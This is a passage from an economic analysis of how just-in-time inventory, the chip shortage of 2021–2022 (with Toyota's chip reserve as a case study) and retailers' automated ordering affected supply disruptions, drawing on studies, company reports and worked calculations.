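By this test, the congestion in container shipping came mainly from demand, since ports were handling more goods at much higher prices. In car making, by contrast, prices rose while output fell, and Ford expected to lose half its production in the second quarter of 2021 for lack of chips. For carmakers this was a failure of supply, although it happened partly because electronics companies were buying more chips.

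A missing buffer can contribute to shortages even when demand is strong, because buffers are partly meant to absorb surges. At the ports and chip plants, however, the missing buffer was spare capacity. Sheffi writes that the transport system was never built to expand as fast as the flow of goods did. A car factory that halved its stock of parts did not reduce the capacity of any port. Blaming just-in-time for the whole crisis would require evidence that it also stopped ports and chipmakers from building capacity, and the evidence about factory stocks doesn't show that.

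### How lean firms compared with others

Julio Ortiz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, has made the most detailed comparison between just-in-time firms and others. For *Spread Too Thin* (2023), Ortiz searched company filings and news reports for phrases such as "just-in-time," "pull system" and "zero inventory," then read each document to confirm the year of adoption and that the firm itself, rather than a supplier, had adopted the method. Together with earlier researchers' lists, the search identified about 185 adopters among some 2,500 publicly traded manufacturers between 1971 and 2019.

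This kind of search misses firms that never announced the change. Surveys in 2007 and 2015 found that about 70 percent of manufacturers used lean methods, so the comparison group probably contains many lean firms, which would tend to hide differences between the groups. To check the dates, Ortiz confirmed that adopters' inventories began to fall in the year recorded for adoption.

After adopting just-in-time, firms held about 13 percent less stock relative to sales. Their sales were 9 percent higher, and their sales per worker were 7.5 percent higher. Adopters' sales growth also varied 17 percent less than that of other firms in the same sector, and their employment growth varied 23 percent less. Ortiz does not treat these differences as proof that just-in-time caused the gains, because more productive firms may have been more likely to adopt it.

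Ortiz measured exposure to supply problems using the backlog of unfilled orders across American manufacturing, divided by new orders so that a boom in demand would not be mistaken for a supply failure. When this ratio rose by 1 percent, sales fell by about 0.24 percent at adopters and 0.16 percent at other firms. A stricter comparison within the same sector and year reduces the difference from 0.08 to 0.05 percentage points. Adopters were therefore about 30 to 50 percent more sensitive to backlogs.

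Ortiz also looked at years when severe weather struck the area around a supplier's headquarters. Among customers of the same supplier in the same year, adopters' sales fell by 8.6 percent more than other firms' sales, and their employment by 6.6 percent more, but this comparison covers only 172 firms. In a looser comparison of 349 firms, the extra falls were 2.5 and 1.4 percent, which could be due to chance. Ortiz expects the measured effect to be too small because headquarters can be far from the factories. An earlier version of *Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz 2022) used weather around each firm's own headquarters and found an extra fall in sales of about 3 percent.

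These results partly support Sheffi's view that just-in-time firms adapt well. Adopters grew more smoothly in ordinary years but did worse when supply was disrupted.

Ortiz's data end in 2019, so they show how lean firms responded to disruptions before the pandemic. In *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains*, Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2022) studied French firms that were buying inputs from China just before its lockdown in early 2020. Between February and June, these firms' domestic sales fell by 5.5 percent and their exports by 5 percent, relative to comparable firms. Firms with relatively high inventories coped better, but buying inputs from several countries did not seem to help.

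Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2024) report in *The effects of the shortage of Chinese inputs on French firms*, a later summary for France's statistics office, that the exposed firms' imports fell by 23.1 percent, 7.4 percentage points more than those of firms with suppliers outside China. Comparing firms by where they bought their inputs separates the Chinese supply shock from changes that affected all French firms. The study is therefore good evidence that holding stock helped when supply failed, although firms with more stock may also have had other strengths.

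The advantage a firm gains over its rivals by holding larger stocks can overstate what the whole economy would gain if all firms did so. If one manufacturer runs out of parts and another does not, some customers will switch to the second. Its extra sales then come partly from the first, so the gap between the two firms' sales is larger than the output that customers lost. Estimating the effect on the economy requires a model of how firms interact.

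### Two versions of an economy-wide estimate

In Ortiz's model, manufacturers need materials, and each order carries a fixed cost that varies at random. A firm orders when the cost is low enough relative to its need. A firm can pay to adopt just-in-time, which lowers its usual ordering costs. It then places smaller orders more often and holds less stock. If a firm has no materials and ordering is too expensive, it produces nothing in that period.

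For the 2023 version, Ortiz fitted the model once to data from 1990 to 2019 and once to data from 1971 to 1989, the early days of just-in-time in the United States. The later economy has 15 percent less stock relative to sales, and its firms earn 8.8 percent higher profits in normal times. Ortiz then made orders suddenly more expensive, enough to reduce the later economy's output by 2.2 percent, as in the United States in 2020. The same shock at first reduces the earlier economy's output by only about 0.5 percent.

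The 2022 version gives much smaller numbers for both the gains and the damage, because Ortiz set up the exercise differently.

| | 2022 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison economy | No firm can adopt just-in-time | Fitted to 1971–1989 |
| Gain in normal times | 1.3% higher firm value | 8.8% higher profits |
| Shock | Materials become harder to produce | Orders become costlier and their cost less predictable |
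| Fall in output that the shock reproduces | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Extra fall because of just-in-time | 0.4 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
| Value of the extra loss | About $100 billion | Just over $300 billion |

The contraction was roughly 15 percent deeper according to the abstract of the 2022 version, and around 13 percent deeper according to the main text. Ortiz's figure for the benefit rose from 1.3 to 8.8 percent, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because one measures firm value and the other measures profits.

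The type of shock probably explains much of the change in the damage. Every firm pays more when materials become harder to produce, but when orders become costly to place, the firms that order often and keep little in reserve suffer most. The choice of comparison economy should have had the opposite effect, since an economy with no just-in-time at all differs more from the present one. In the 2023 version, Ortiz also combined the two shocks, and the extra fall shrank from 1.7 to about 1 percentage point.

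The model supports the claim that lean stocks deepen a supply crisis, but it can't show how much they did so in the pandemic. Ortiz deliberately left out the fall in demand for services, the disruption of the labor market and the government's response. Restaurants and airlines lost business in 2020 mainly because people stayed home. The $300 billion figure therefore shows what lean stocks would have cost if a supply disruption had caused the entire fall in output that year. The model also doesn't reproduce 2021, when the economy was growing again but many goods remained scarce.

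Ortiz cites a similar result from modeling by George Alessandria and colleagues, in which shipping delays do more damage to the economy when inventories are low.

### How long larger stocks would have lasted

Sheffi argues that in a long, worldwide shortage, extra stock only delays the moment when production stops. If a firm holds enough inputs for R days and deliveries fall short of its needs by a fraction g, its stock lasts R/g days. A nine-day stock lasts nine days if deliveries stop, but 90 days if they fall 10 percent short.

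*The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*, a simulation of a lockdown in a very large city, assumes that firms aim to hold nine days' worth of inventory on average, based on a model fitted to the 2011 earthquake in Japan. In the United States, the ratio of inventories to sales was 23 percent lower in 1990–2019 than in 1971–1989. As an illustration, if nine days' worth remained after a fall of that size, firms would previously have held about 11.7 days' worth.

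| Shortfall in deliveries | Nine-day stock lasts | Earlier, larger stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 days | 11.7 days |
| 50% | 18 days | 23 days |
| 10% | 90 days | 117 days |

The larger stock would have prevented some stoppages in early 2020, but in a shortage that lasted a year, it would have kept the average firm running a few days to a few weeks longer. This calculation leaves out the possibility, which Ortiz includes, that firms with little stock slow production before they run out, to make their materials last. It also treats all inputs alike, although a firm can hold much more of the few that are hardest to replace, as Toyota did with computer chips.

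Inventories had also stopped shrinking relative to sales well before the pandemic. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota-style methods, points out that the American ratio of inventory to sales had been rising since 2010 and had returned to its 2000 level. However, the institute adds that much of this inventory had moved onto container ships. Goods at sea count as inventory, but factories can't use them until they arrive.

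Extra stock can relieve a general shortage only if firms build it before the crisis. Once goods are scarce, a firm that builds a reserve leaves less for others. Choi and colleagues write that companies trying to build reserves during the chip shortage ordered much more than they needed and made the shortage worse. A sudden move away from just-in-time in 2021 would therefore have added to the shortages.

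### Whether cutting stock was a mistake

A strategy that does badly in a crisis can still be worth having if crises are rare enough. In the 2022 version, Ortiz tested this by asking whether a planner who cared about households' welfare would prefer an economy without just-in-time. The planner would keep just-in-time even after a shock as large as the pandemic. The shock to the production of materials would have to be about ten times as severe to reverse the result.

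The main text of the 2023 version does not repeat this test, but its figures allow a rough check. Ortiz estimates that the leaner economy's lasting benefit to households is worth 0.38 percent of their consumption. American consumer spending was about $14.4 trillion in 2019, so the benefit is about $55 billion a year. The extra loss of output, just over $300 billion, equals between five and six years of that benefit. On these numbers, the losses from lean stocks would outweigh the benefits only if disruptions on the scale of 2020 came more often than once every five to six years. Lost output is not the same as lost welfare, so the calculation gives only a sense of scale.

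Both results depend on why firms became lean. In Ortiz's model, firms cut stock because ordering has become cheaper, which is a real saving. Ortiz acknowledges that the conclusion could change if firms cut stock under pressure from investors, or if the model included the links between firms. The second possibility is serious because firms in Elliott and colleagues' model of supply networks spend too little on reliability. If the same is true of reserves, just-in-time could benefit companies greatly and still leave the economy with too little stock.

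A company can also limit just-in-time to parts of its supply chain. Choi and colleagues propose using it in the parts where demand is steady and the plants are close together, with buffers where those parts meet. The buffers could be stock, spare capacity or facilities that several companies share. One buffer might also serve two product lines that face different risks, such as a political dispute and a natural disaster.

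Suppose two lines share one reserve, and each line has an independent 5 percent chance of an interruption in a given year. The chance that both will need the reserve in the same year is only 0.25 percent, so one reserve would work almost as well as two. But a pandemic can interrupt both lines at once, and then the shared reserve is too small.

Holding more of everything also has risks. Sheffi warned, in remarks quoted by Supply Chain Digest (2022), that companies would be left with "bloated inventories" when demand collapsed.

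### The four questions

Some firms made low stock the goal, and so optimized a single measure of efficiency. Toyota instead pursued quality and speed, and it kept stock where it judged supplies to be at risk.

Companies that adopted just-in-time methods held less material relative to their sales, which left them with a smaller buffer against disruption. This contributed to some of the damage in early 2020, as the French importers' experience shows. By 2021 the worst bottlenecks were in ports, shipping and chip production. Larger stocks could have kept factories running for longer, but the shortage of capacity would have remained.

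Firms with more stock did better when supplies failed, while just-in-time firms had higher and steadier sales in ordinary years. Neither comparison covers the most severe shortages, because Ortiz's data end before the pandemic and the French results end in June 2020. For 2021, the best available comparison is among carmakers, which all needed the same kinds of chips but had prepared very differently for a shortage.

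## Car makers, the chip shortage and Toyota's reserve

From the end of 2020, car makers around the world stopped assembly lines because they could not get enough microcontrollers, small chips that run functions such as braking, steering and ignition. The forecasting firm S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced the industry's output by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, about a tenth of its 2018 output, and by another 3 million in 2022.

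Estimates of lost production differ because nobody can observe how many cars factories would otherwise have built. S&P Global Mobility compares car makers' announced cuts with its own estimate of their production plans. AutoForecast Solutions counted more than 10.5 million lost vehicles in 2021 and nearly 4.4 million in 2022, according to Emkay's *Microchip Shortage*. Allianz's *Missing chips cost EUR100bn to the European auto sector* puts the total shortfall at about 18 million.

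### How car makers lost their place in the queue

In spring 2020, lockdowns closed car factories and sales fell. Car makers and their direct suppliers ran down their stocks. The companies that sell them chips canceled orders at foundries, which manufacture chips for other firms, S&P Global reported at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021), people working and studying at home were buying more electronics, and chipmakers gave the freed capacity to that market.

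Figures from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC indicate the size of the cut. In July 2021, according to the electronics news site Evertiq, TSMC expected its third-quarter capacity for car microcontrollers to be 60 percent above its output a year earlier and 30 percent above the pre-pandemic level. Its output in the third quarter of 2020 must therefore have been about 19 percent below the pre-pandemic level.

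Car sales recovered in the second half of 2020. By November, Harman, which makes car audio and display systems, was running short of processors. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said his company received the first warnings in December, TechCentral reports. Fiat Chrysler then closed plants in Ontario and Mexico, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Semiconductor shortage forces automobile production cuts*.

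According to S&P Global Mobility, the usual lead time for a chip order was three to four months before the pandemic and a year or longer in 2021 and 2022. A chip passes through two kinds of plant. The first forms circuits on a silicon wafer, and the second cuts up the wafer, packages each chip and tests it.

In early 2021 wafer plants were the main limit on chip supply, and a winter storm in Texas and a fire at the Japanese chipmaker Renesas worsened the shortage. Fulthorpe and Amsrud, analysts at IHS Markit, wrote that by August packaging and testing had also become a serious limit. COVID-19 had closed plants in Malaysia, and new packaging machines took up to 40 weeks to arrive, largely because the machines' makers could not get chips.

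| Period | Vehicles lost | Running share of the 2021–2022 loss |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2021 | 1.44 million | 12% |
| April–June 2021 | 2.60 million | 32% |
| July–September 2021 | 3.5 million | 60% |
| October–December 2021 | about 2 million | 76% |
| 2022 | 3 million | 100% |

The first two rows are Fulthorpe and Amsrud's estimates from August 2021, and the fourth is the remainder of S&P Global Mobility's total for the year.

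### The rules behind the decisions

Under the base-stock rule, car makers would have cut their orders sharply. Suppose a firm uses 100 chips a week and waits 16 weeks for delivery. Without safety stock, its base-stock level is 1,600 chips. If the sales forecast falls to 80 a week, the level falls to 1,280, and the firm should order nothing for four weeks while it uses up the difference. Canceling also cost little. The chipmaker Microchip, for example, had traditionally given customers 90 days to cancel.

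The rule treats the supplier's lead time as fixed. In 2020 the lead time depended partly on what buyers did, because a buyer that canceled an order lost its place in line to someone else, and the formula has no term for that loss.

Foundries also had good reasons for their choice. A chip plant is expensive to leave idle, and car chips mostly use older designs with low profit margins. The Congressional Research Service reports that the car industry brought in only 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. Building a new plant takes at least two years, and foundries feared the orders would vanish before it opened. Chipmakers committed $382 billion to expansion, but IHS Markit estimated that only 6 percent would help with the older chips that cars need.

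A missing chip can cost a car maker far more than the chip's price. The average car contained about $500 worth of chips in 2020, and some of them cost a few dollars. But a maker can't sell a car without a working brake controller, and it can't easily substitute a phone chip because cars require different levels of testing. The US Department of Commerce reports that the industry built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021, and that some analysts put the lost revenue above $210 billion, or about $26,000 a car.

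Even when the formula counts the whole loss from a missing chip, it doesn't justify months of stock unless the planner also expects that deliveries might stop or slow down. Suppose a $5 chip costs 2 cents a week to hold, and a car that waits a week for it costs the maker $20. The critical ratio is then 99.9 percent. With normally distributed demand and a steady lead time, the maker needs less than twice the safety stock of a firm that aims for 95 percent.

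### Duplicate orders and a shared supplier

In March 2021 Liu blamed part of the shortage on "double booking" by customers who were unsure of their supplies, according to the Taipei Times (2021). TSMC was shipping more chips than its customers were selling in finished products, so Liu concluded that someone was stockpiling them. Verdict reports that he had the data searched to find out which customers were doing this, and that TSMC redirected chips to those that really needed them.

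Buyers, by contrast, reported that their stocks had shrunk. The median buyer's stock of the hardest-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 days' supply in 2021, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022). Both accounts could be true if distributors or a few large customers held the missing chips. Buyers also had a reason to stress how little they had, because the government questioning them was seeking $52 billion for chip production.

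A firm that wanted every chip it ordered could also appear to be hoarding. In the example above, suppose that demand returns to 100 chips a week and the lead time has grown to 52 weeks. The base-stock level rises from 1,280 to 5,200, so the firm orders an extra 39 weeks' worth at once. Liu's evidence shows that some customers stockpiled, but it doesn't distinguish duplicate orders from orders like this one.

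Microchip responded by giving priority to customers who placed 12 months of orders they could not cancel, which removed much of the reason for customers to exaggerate their orders.

Buying electronic control units from many suppliers gave car makers less protection than it seemed to, because an estimated 70 percent of the microcontrollers in those units came from TSMC. The top seven microcontroller vendors held about 98 percent of the market, according to IHS figures that 42HOW (2021) reported.

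### How Toyota chose what to protect

Toyota had discovered the same weakness ten years earlier. The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut its production by more than 60 percent within weeks. When the company checked its supply chain, it found that most of its direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers, not the wide variety it had assumed, according to UChicago News' *How to build a better supply chain*.

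Toyota then built a database called Rescue, which maps its suppliers and their suppliers. Fortune (2021) reports that Rescue cut the time needed to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours.

Shirouzu's Reuters article *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, based on accounts from four people at Toyota and in the chip business, describes how the company chose its reserves. Toyota estimated that the disaster might affect its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials. It listed 500 that needed a secure supply, including chips from Renesas. It required suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long a new order took to arrive, so that the stock would last until replacements came if deliveries stopped.

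Parts makers, chipmakers and traders hold most of Toyota's chip reserve. Toyota pays for it by returning to suppliers part of the savings from the price cuts it demands of them every year. A company spokesman called the plan "a classic lean solution", because lean production is supposed to reveal which bottlenecks are dangerous.

The reserve looks cheap compared with the profit it protects. At $500 of chips per car, a four-month reserve ties up $167 for each car built in a year. If capital and storage cost 10 percent a year, that adds about $17 to the cost of a car. If each lost car costs the maker $3,000 in profit, the reserve pays for itself if it prevents the loss of a tenth of a year's output at least once every 18 years. If it prevents only half of that loss, it has to do so at least once every nine years to break even.

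The shortage may have cost car makers less than this assumes. They raised prices, cut discounts and put scarce chips into their most profitable models, and S&P Global Mobility notes that some made larger profits on fewer cars. Car buyers and laid-off workers bore part of the loss, and a car maker concerned only with its own profits has no reason to consider that part.

### Toyota's output in 2021

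By March 2021 Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had slowed or suspended some production, while Toyota raised its output for the financial year ending that month. Toyota's production stayed largely on target until May, according to Barrett's *How Toyota kept making cars when the chips were down*. Toyota said that chip shortages would reduce its production in Japan by 20,000 vehicles, less than 1 percent of a year's output there, while Ford expected to lose half its output for the second quarter. Fortune (2022) reports that Toyota outsold General Motors in the United States for the first time that quarter.

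The reserve covered only the parts Toyota had chosen for it. In February 2021 another earthquake off Fukushima delayed deliveries from several suppliers, and Toyota stopped 14 of its 28 assembly lines in Japan for some shifts over four days, according to IHS Markit.

In August the company announced a much larger cut. *Auto chip shortages may extend into Q2 2022* (2021) reports that Toyota was reducing September production from 900,000 vehicles to 500,000 because of chip and labor shortages. Toyota had based its reserve on normal lead times, but lead times had since grown to a year or more. A three-month stock lasts nine months if deliveries fall a third short, so a shortage that began around the end of 2020 could well have used it up by September. The closures in Southeast Asia also affected every type of chip, including sensors and power chips, and the reserve could not offset the labor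 shortage.

Toyota's response was to enlarge the reserve. In September it reportedly told some suppliers to hold five months' worth of chips instead of three.

Toyota had other advantages besides its stock. The company opened its own chip plant in 1989 and ran it for three decades, so its engineers understood how suppliers made chips. Its contracts obliged Harman to put Toyota first when chips ran short. Some of the chips that kept Toyota's lines running would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so the industry as a whole would have gained less from such reserves than Toyota did.

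### The chip disruptions of 2025 and 2026

By late 2021 other car makers had begun to deal directly with chipmakers. That November General Motors announced partnerships with seven of them, and Ford made an agreement with the foundry GlobalFoundries. But S&P Global Mobility warned in 2023 that there was still too little capacity to make older types of chip.

The dispute over Nexperia tested these changes. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap, basic chips for cars in very large numbers. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia's management, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations. Honda had to stop production at a factory in Mexico.

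About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from one packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Toyota found the same kind of hidden concentration in 2011.

Nexperia's Chinese side has since found other sources of wafers, and *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* (Li, 2026) describes increasingly separate networks in China and Europe. In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

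That month its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, called the company "totally oversubscribed". Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) quotes him as saying the car industry was suffering "quite heavily". Competitors had moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centers, and investment in the older technology had lagged for years.

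Memory chips became scarce for the same reason. In June 2026, groups representing American car makers, retailers and other industries warned the government about the shortage, according to TechNews' *搶不到記憶體 美汽車、消費電子產業籲政府解決* (2026). General Motors signed a long-term supply agreement with the memory maker Micron, and Ford followed in early July, according to Mishra's *Ford signs long-term chip supply deal with Micron, following GM* (2026). Seven large parts suppliers and other partners soon did the same.

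These agreements came after the market had tightened. Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* reports that cloud and AI companies had already secured most of the available supply through long-term contracts, and that other customers were getting 60 to 70 percent of the volumes they requested. The true shortfall is smaller if customers padded their requests. Higher memory prices have added about €2 billion to costs at the parts maker Bosch. The company expects memory, circuit boards and capacitors to add $300 to $450 to the cost of even a basic gasoline car next year.

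The changes have therefore only partly protected car makers. The memory shortage has reportedly mainly raised their costs, without causing plant closures on the scale of 2021. But they still compete with richer customers for chip capacity, and the Nexperia dispute showed that a shortage of a cheap component could still stop a factory.

### The four questions

Most car makers bought electronics just in time to avoid holding stock, so they were following a measure of efficiency. They cut their orders in 2020 in response to a sales forecast, and ordering software would have recommended much the same. Together these choices removed two buffers, their stock of chips and their place in the foundries' queue.

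Much of the damage in the first half of 2021 came from poor preparation for a chip shortage. The industry lost production of about 4 million vehicles in those six months, while Toyota, which was better prepared, lost few for lack of chips. The industry lost another 8.5 million over the rest of 2021 and 2022, when even Toyota was cutting production.

Fixed capacity is the better explanation for the length of the shortage. Chip plants had been running above 90 percent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020, so they could make few extra chips. If car makers had kept their orders, they would have had more chips and electronics makers fewer. The memory shortage of 2026 suggests that competition for capacity can hurt car makers even when they have not cut their orders.

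Chip-making capacity would have limited car production less in 2021 if car makers had bought chips earlier. The industry built about 88 million vehicles in 2019. At that rate, two months' worth of chips, the low end of Toyota's range, would have been enough for almost 15 million vehicles, more than the 12.5 million lost to the shortage. Chip plants were less busy before the shortage and could have produced this stock over several years.

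This calculation optimistically assumes that every firm would have held the right chips, which Toyota's production cut in September 2021 shows is unlikely. Thin stocks and canceled orders probably explain much of the loss in early 2021. They explain a smaller share of the later losses, which larger reserves would have delayed and reduced without ending the shortage.

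## Retailers' automated ordering from 2020 to 2022

Car makers canceled chip orders because they expected weak sales, then ran short when buyers returned. Large American retailers also ran short in 2020, when demand for some goods jumped within days. In 2022 they had too much stock and marked down televisions, furniture and clothes they had ordered months before. Ordering software may have contributed to both the retailers' shortages and their later surplus, but the companies' own accounts suggest that managers' choices and a lack of warehouse capacity mattered at least as much.

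### From past sales to an order

An automated ordering system uses past sales to forecast demand, then turns the forecast into an order. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes buying systems that try to minimize a company's expected cost. To apply the critical-ratio rule, these systems need the probability of each level of demand, not just a single best guess. Amazon once used a patchwork of forecasting models for this. According to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, it now uses a single model that can also forecast demand for products with little sales history.

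These methods work as long as customers behave much as they did in the data. Suppose a shop sells 100 bags of flour a week and forecasts each week's demand as the average of the previous eight weeks. Demand then doubles for six weeks and returns to normal.

| Week | Actual demand | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 50% too low |
| 4 | 200 | 137.5 | 31% too low |
| 7 | 100 | 175 | 75% too high |
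| 9 | 100 | 175 | 75% too high |
| 12 | 100 | 137.5 | 38% too high |
| 15 | 100 | 100 | none |

The shop orders too little during the surge and too much afterward, and the forecast peaks when demand is already back to normal. If the shop ran out during the surge, its records would not include the unmet demand, and its forecasts would be even lower.

Software that adjusts for seasons can also base its orders on an unusual year. The Verge Today gives the example of a company that sells a lot of lawnmowers one April and uses that figure to stock up for the next. If a lockdown or a government payment caused the first April's sales, the company will stock the wrong amount for the second.

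The same forecast error costs a retailer more when lead times are longer. Suppose a forecast is 10 percent too high and the retailer can't cancel its orders. By the time a corrected order arrives, the surplus equals less than half a week's sales if the lead time is four weeks, and almost four weeks' sales if it is nine months.

### What Amazon changed in spring 2020

Early in the pandemic, phone cases, phone chargers and Lego dropped off Amazon's list of top sellers within a few days, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Automation is in a tailspin* (2020). Panic buying cleared out some products while others sat on the shelves, as Harvard Business Review's *Predicting Consumer Demand in an Unpredictable World* describes.

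The evidence that this broke particular ordering systems is thin. *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* cites the consulting firm Pactera Edge, which said that a rise in bulk orders broke a client's predictive inventory system. Pactera Edge sells AI services, so it had an interest in telling such stories.

In a March notice to outside sellers, Amazon (2020) wrote that some household staples and medical supplies were out of stock, and that it would give priority to these and other products in high demand. Until April 5, sellers of anything else could not create new shipments to Amazon's warehouses, though Amazon still accepted shipments created before the notice. It also stopped placing orders with some of the brands that sell to it directly, according to news text archived by News Sniffer.

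Chain Drug Review's *Amazon stops shipments of non-essential items, adds 100,000 jobs* lists the six categories Amazon prioritized: baby products, health and household, beauty and personal care, grocery, industrial and scientific, and pet supplies. These categories were cruder than a system that sets a separate order for each product. They included beauty products but not office equipment, which many people suddenly needed at home.

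Even with a better forecast, Amazon would have needed a rule for deciding which goods went first, because its warehouses could not take in everything as fast as customers wanted it. Jeffrey Maurer, the vice president in charge of inventory planning, told Amazon Science that most of the company's systems had treated demand for each item as independent of demand for the others. He said that COVID-19 brought capacity management "to the forefront" because the company now had to get it exactly right at every facility.

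Amazon normally has time to add capacity. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told investors that the company spends months preparing for the holidays and Prime Day, its annual sale, but that the COVID crisis "allowed for no such preparation", as quoted in Revolutionized's *5 Things We Can Learn From Amazon Prime Days*.

The shortage of some goods at Amazon therefore had at least two causes, a jump in demand that no one could have predicted from past sales and a limit on what the warehouses could handle. Amazon has not published what its software recommended that March, so outsiders can't tell how far the forecasts lagged or how many orders people changed one by one. Amazon has also deployed a forecasting model that picks out the past periods most relevant to the one ahead, and reports that accuracy has improved substantially. The model should help most when some past period resembles the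 one being forecast.

Grocers have published much less about the orders they changed by hand. Walmart, the largest American grocer, discussed its shortages in the *WMT Q2 2023 Earnings Call* in August 2022. The head of its Sam's Club warehouse stores said the chain had struggled for two years to have enough inventory. That experience influenced what Walmart bought next.

### The surplus of 2022

In spring 2022 Americans moved their spending from goods for the home to travel and going out, and spent more of their budgets on food as its price rose. Target's customers bought fewer televisions and small kitchen appliances and over 50 percent more luggage. Target (2022) reported that its operating income fell 43.3 percent in the quarter ending in April.

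The company then underestimated the damage twice. In May it forecast an operating profit of about 5.3 percent of revenue for the following quarter. In June it announced deeper markdowns and canceled orders, and cut the forecast to about 2 percent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facing huge inventory, Target cuts vendor orders, prices* (2022). The actual figure was 1.2 percent, down from 9.8 percent a year earlier.

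The table compares the two retailers in the quarter that ended in July 2022, using their reports to investors. Comparable sales leave out the effect of opening new stores.

| | Target | Walmart's US stores |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, compared with a year earlier | up 36% | up 26% |
| Comparable sales | up 2.6% | up 6.5% |
| Operating income | down 87% | down about 7% |
| Orders cut | more than $1.5 billion of fall goods | "billions of dollars" |

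At the end of July 2022, Target held $15.3 billion of inventory, $4.1 billion more than a year earlier (Target, 2022). Its net earnings fell by 89.9 percent, to $183 million. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after paying for the goods, fell from 30.4 to 21.5 percent. On sales of $25.7 billion, that drop amounts to about $2.3 billion, slightly more than the fall in operating income. Target attributed the drop mainly to inventory markdowns and write-downs, but higher costs for freight, theft and warehouse staff also contributed.

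Only about $1.5 billion of the $11 billion increase in Walmart's US inventory was stock the company would have liked to "make go away". Its finance chief attributed about 40 percent of the increase, or $4.4 billion, to inflation. The remaining $5 billion or so reflected the company's growth and a recovery from the previous year's empty shelves.

The surplus still reduced Walmart's profits. In May the company expected operating income for the year to stay about the same. In July Walmart (2022) warned that operating income would fall by 11 to 13 percent, because shoppers were spending more on food and the company had to cut prices to clear other goods, particularly clothing.

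### Software, managers and late deliveries

Neither company blamed its ordering software. In Target's *TGT Q1 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), executives said they had expected a slowdown because the government payments that had lifted sales of clothes, furniture and electronics a year earlier would not recur. Target used many internal and external forecasts to estimate the effect, but the shift was much larger than it expected. Michael Fiddelke, the finance chief, later referred to "some of the categories that we misforecast". Target has not disclosed how much of the error came from statistical models and how much from the people who interpreted them.

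Managers also chose to hold more stock. Fiddelke said Target was bringing goods in early to protect itself against disrupted deliveries. In Walmart's *Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2022), executives described "aggressive inventory buys" over several quarters to keep products on the shelves. Both companies were responding to the shortages of the previous two years, and would probably have ended up with a surplus even if their forecasts had been somewhat better.

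Some of Walmart's goods also arrived late, and clothes or garden furniture that miss their season usually sell only at a discount. Cool spring weather hurt the same categories. Walmart put the unexpected markdowns in its US stores at about $100 million for the quarter that ended in April. That was a small part of the fall in its operating income, from $6.9 billion to $5.3 billion, shown in its quarterly filing. The company attributed about a third of its shortfall against plan to excess staff, a third to fuel and a third to general merchandise, including storage costs and weak sales of profitable goods.

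Long lead times made the errors hard to reverse. Many of the orders that Target canceled in June had a production lead time of nine months, so it had placed some of them during the boom in home goods. The cancellations also passed part of the swing in demand on to suppliers, as in the bullwhip effect, although Target said it was working with them to cover their costs.

Macy's and Kohl's reported rising inventories in the same season. When several retailers make the same error at once, a change in customers' spending is a more likely cause than a fault in one company's software. But the retailers may have used similar forecasting methods, which would have failed together. To separate the software's errors from managers' errors, researchers would need to compare the orders each system recommended with the orders buyers placed. Neither Target nor Walmart has published those records.

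Target's lack of storage space made the surplus more expensive. The chief executive, Brian Cornell, said the company had "very little slack capacity" after two years of rapid growth, and the unwanted goods were mostly bulky. Christina Hennington, the chief growth officer, said Target could have kept those products and sold them over time. Instead, it marked many of them down to make room for food, cosmetics and household goods that were selling quickly. Target also rented temporary storage, secured more space near ports and planned five new distribution centers.

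### When human overrides help

An override, a human decision that replaces the system's recommendation, should help when a person knows something that isn't in the data. Amazon's forecasts repeatedly missed demand for clear backpacks across the United States because the algorithm had not accounted for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour and the bags that stadiums allowed, according to Inside Retail's *Inside Amazon’s algorithm for smarter inventory and demand planning* (2025). Someone who followed the tour could have supplied that information.

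People also override good recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested how profit changed when merchants at a car parts retailer could overrule a data-driven tool for choosing which products to stop stocking. On average, the overrides lowered profit. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products.

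A plausible explanation is that an old product's sales history already reflects most of what a merchant knows about it, while a new product's history is too short to be informative. If so, human judgment should also be more useful after a sudden change in demand, when every product's history becomes less informative, but the experiment did not test this.

A calculation shows how much the conditions can matter. Suppose the software's forecast is typically off by 20 units and a planner's by 30, and their errors are independent and unbiased. The most accurate forecast is an average of the two, weighted by the inverse square of their typical errors. Now suppose a sudden change raises the software's typical error to 100 units and the planner's to 50.

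| | Software alone | Planner alone | Best weighted average | Weight on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | 20 | 30 | 17 | 69% |
| After a sudden change | 100 | 50 | 45 | 20% |

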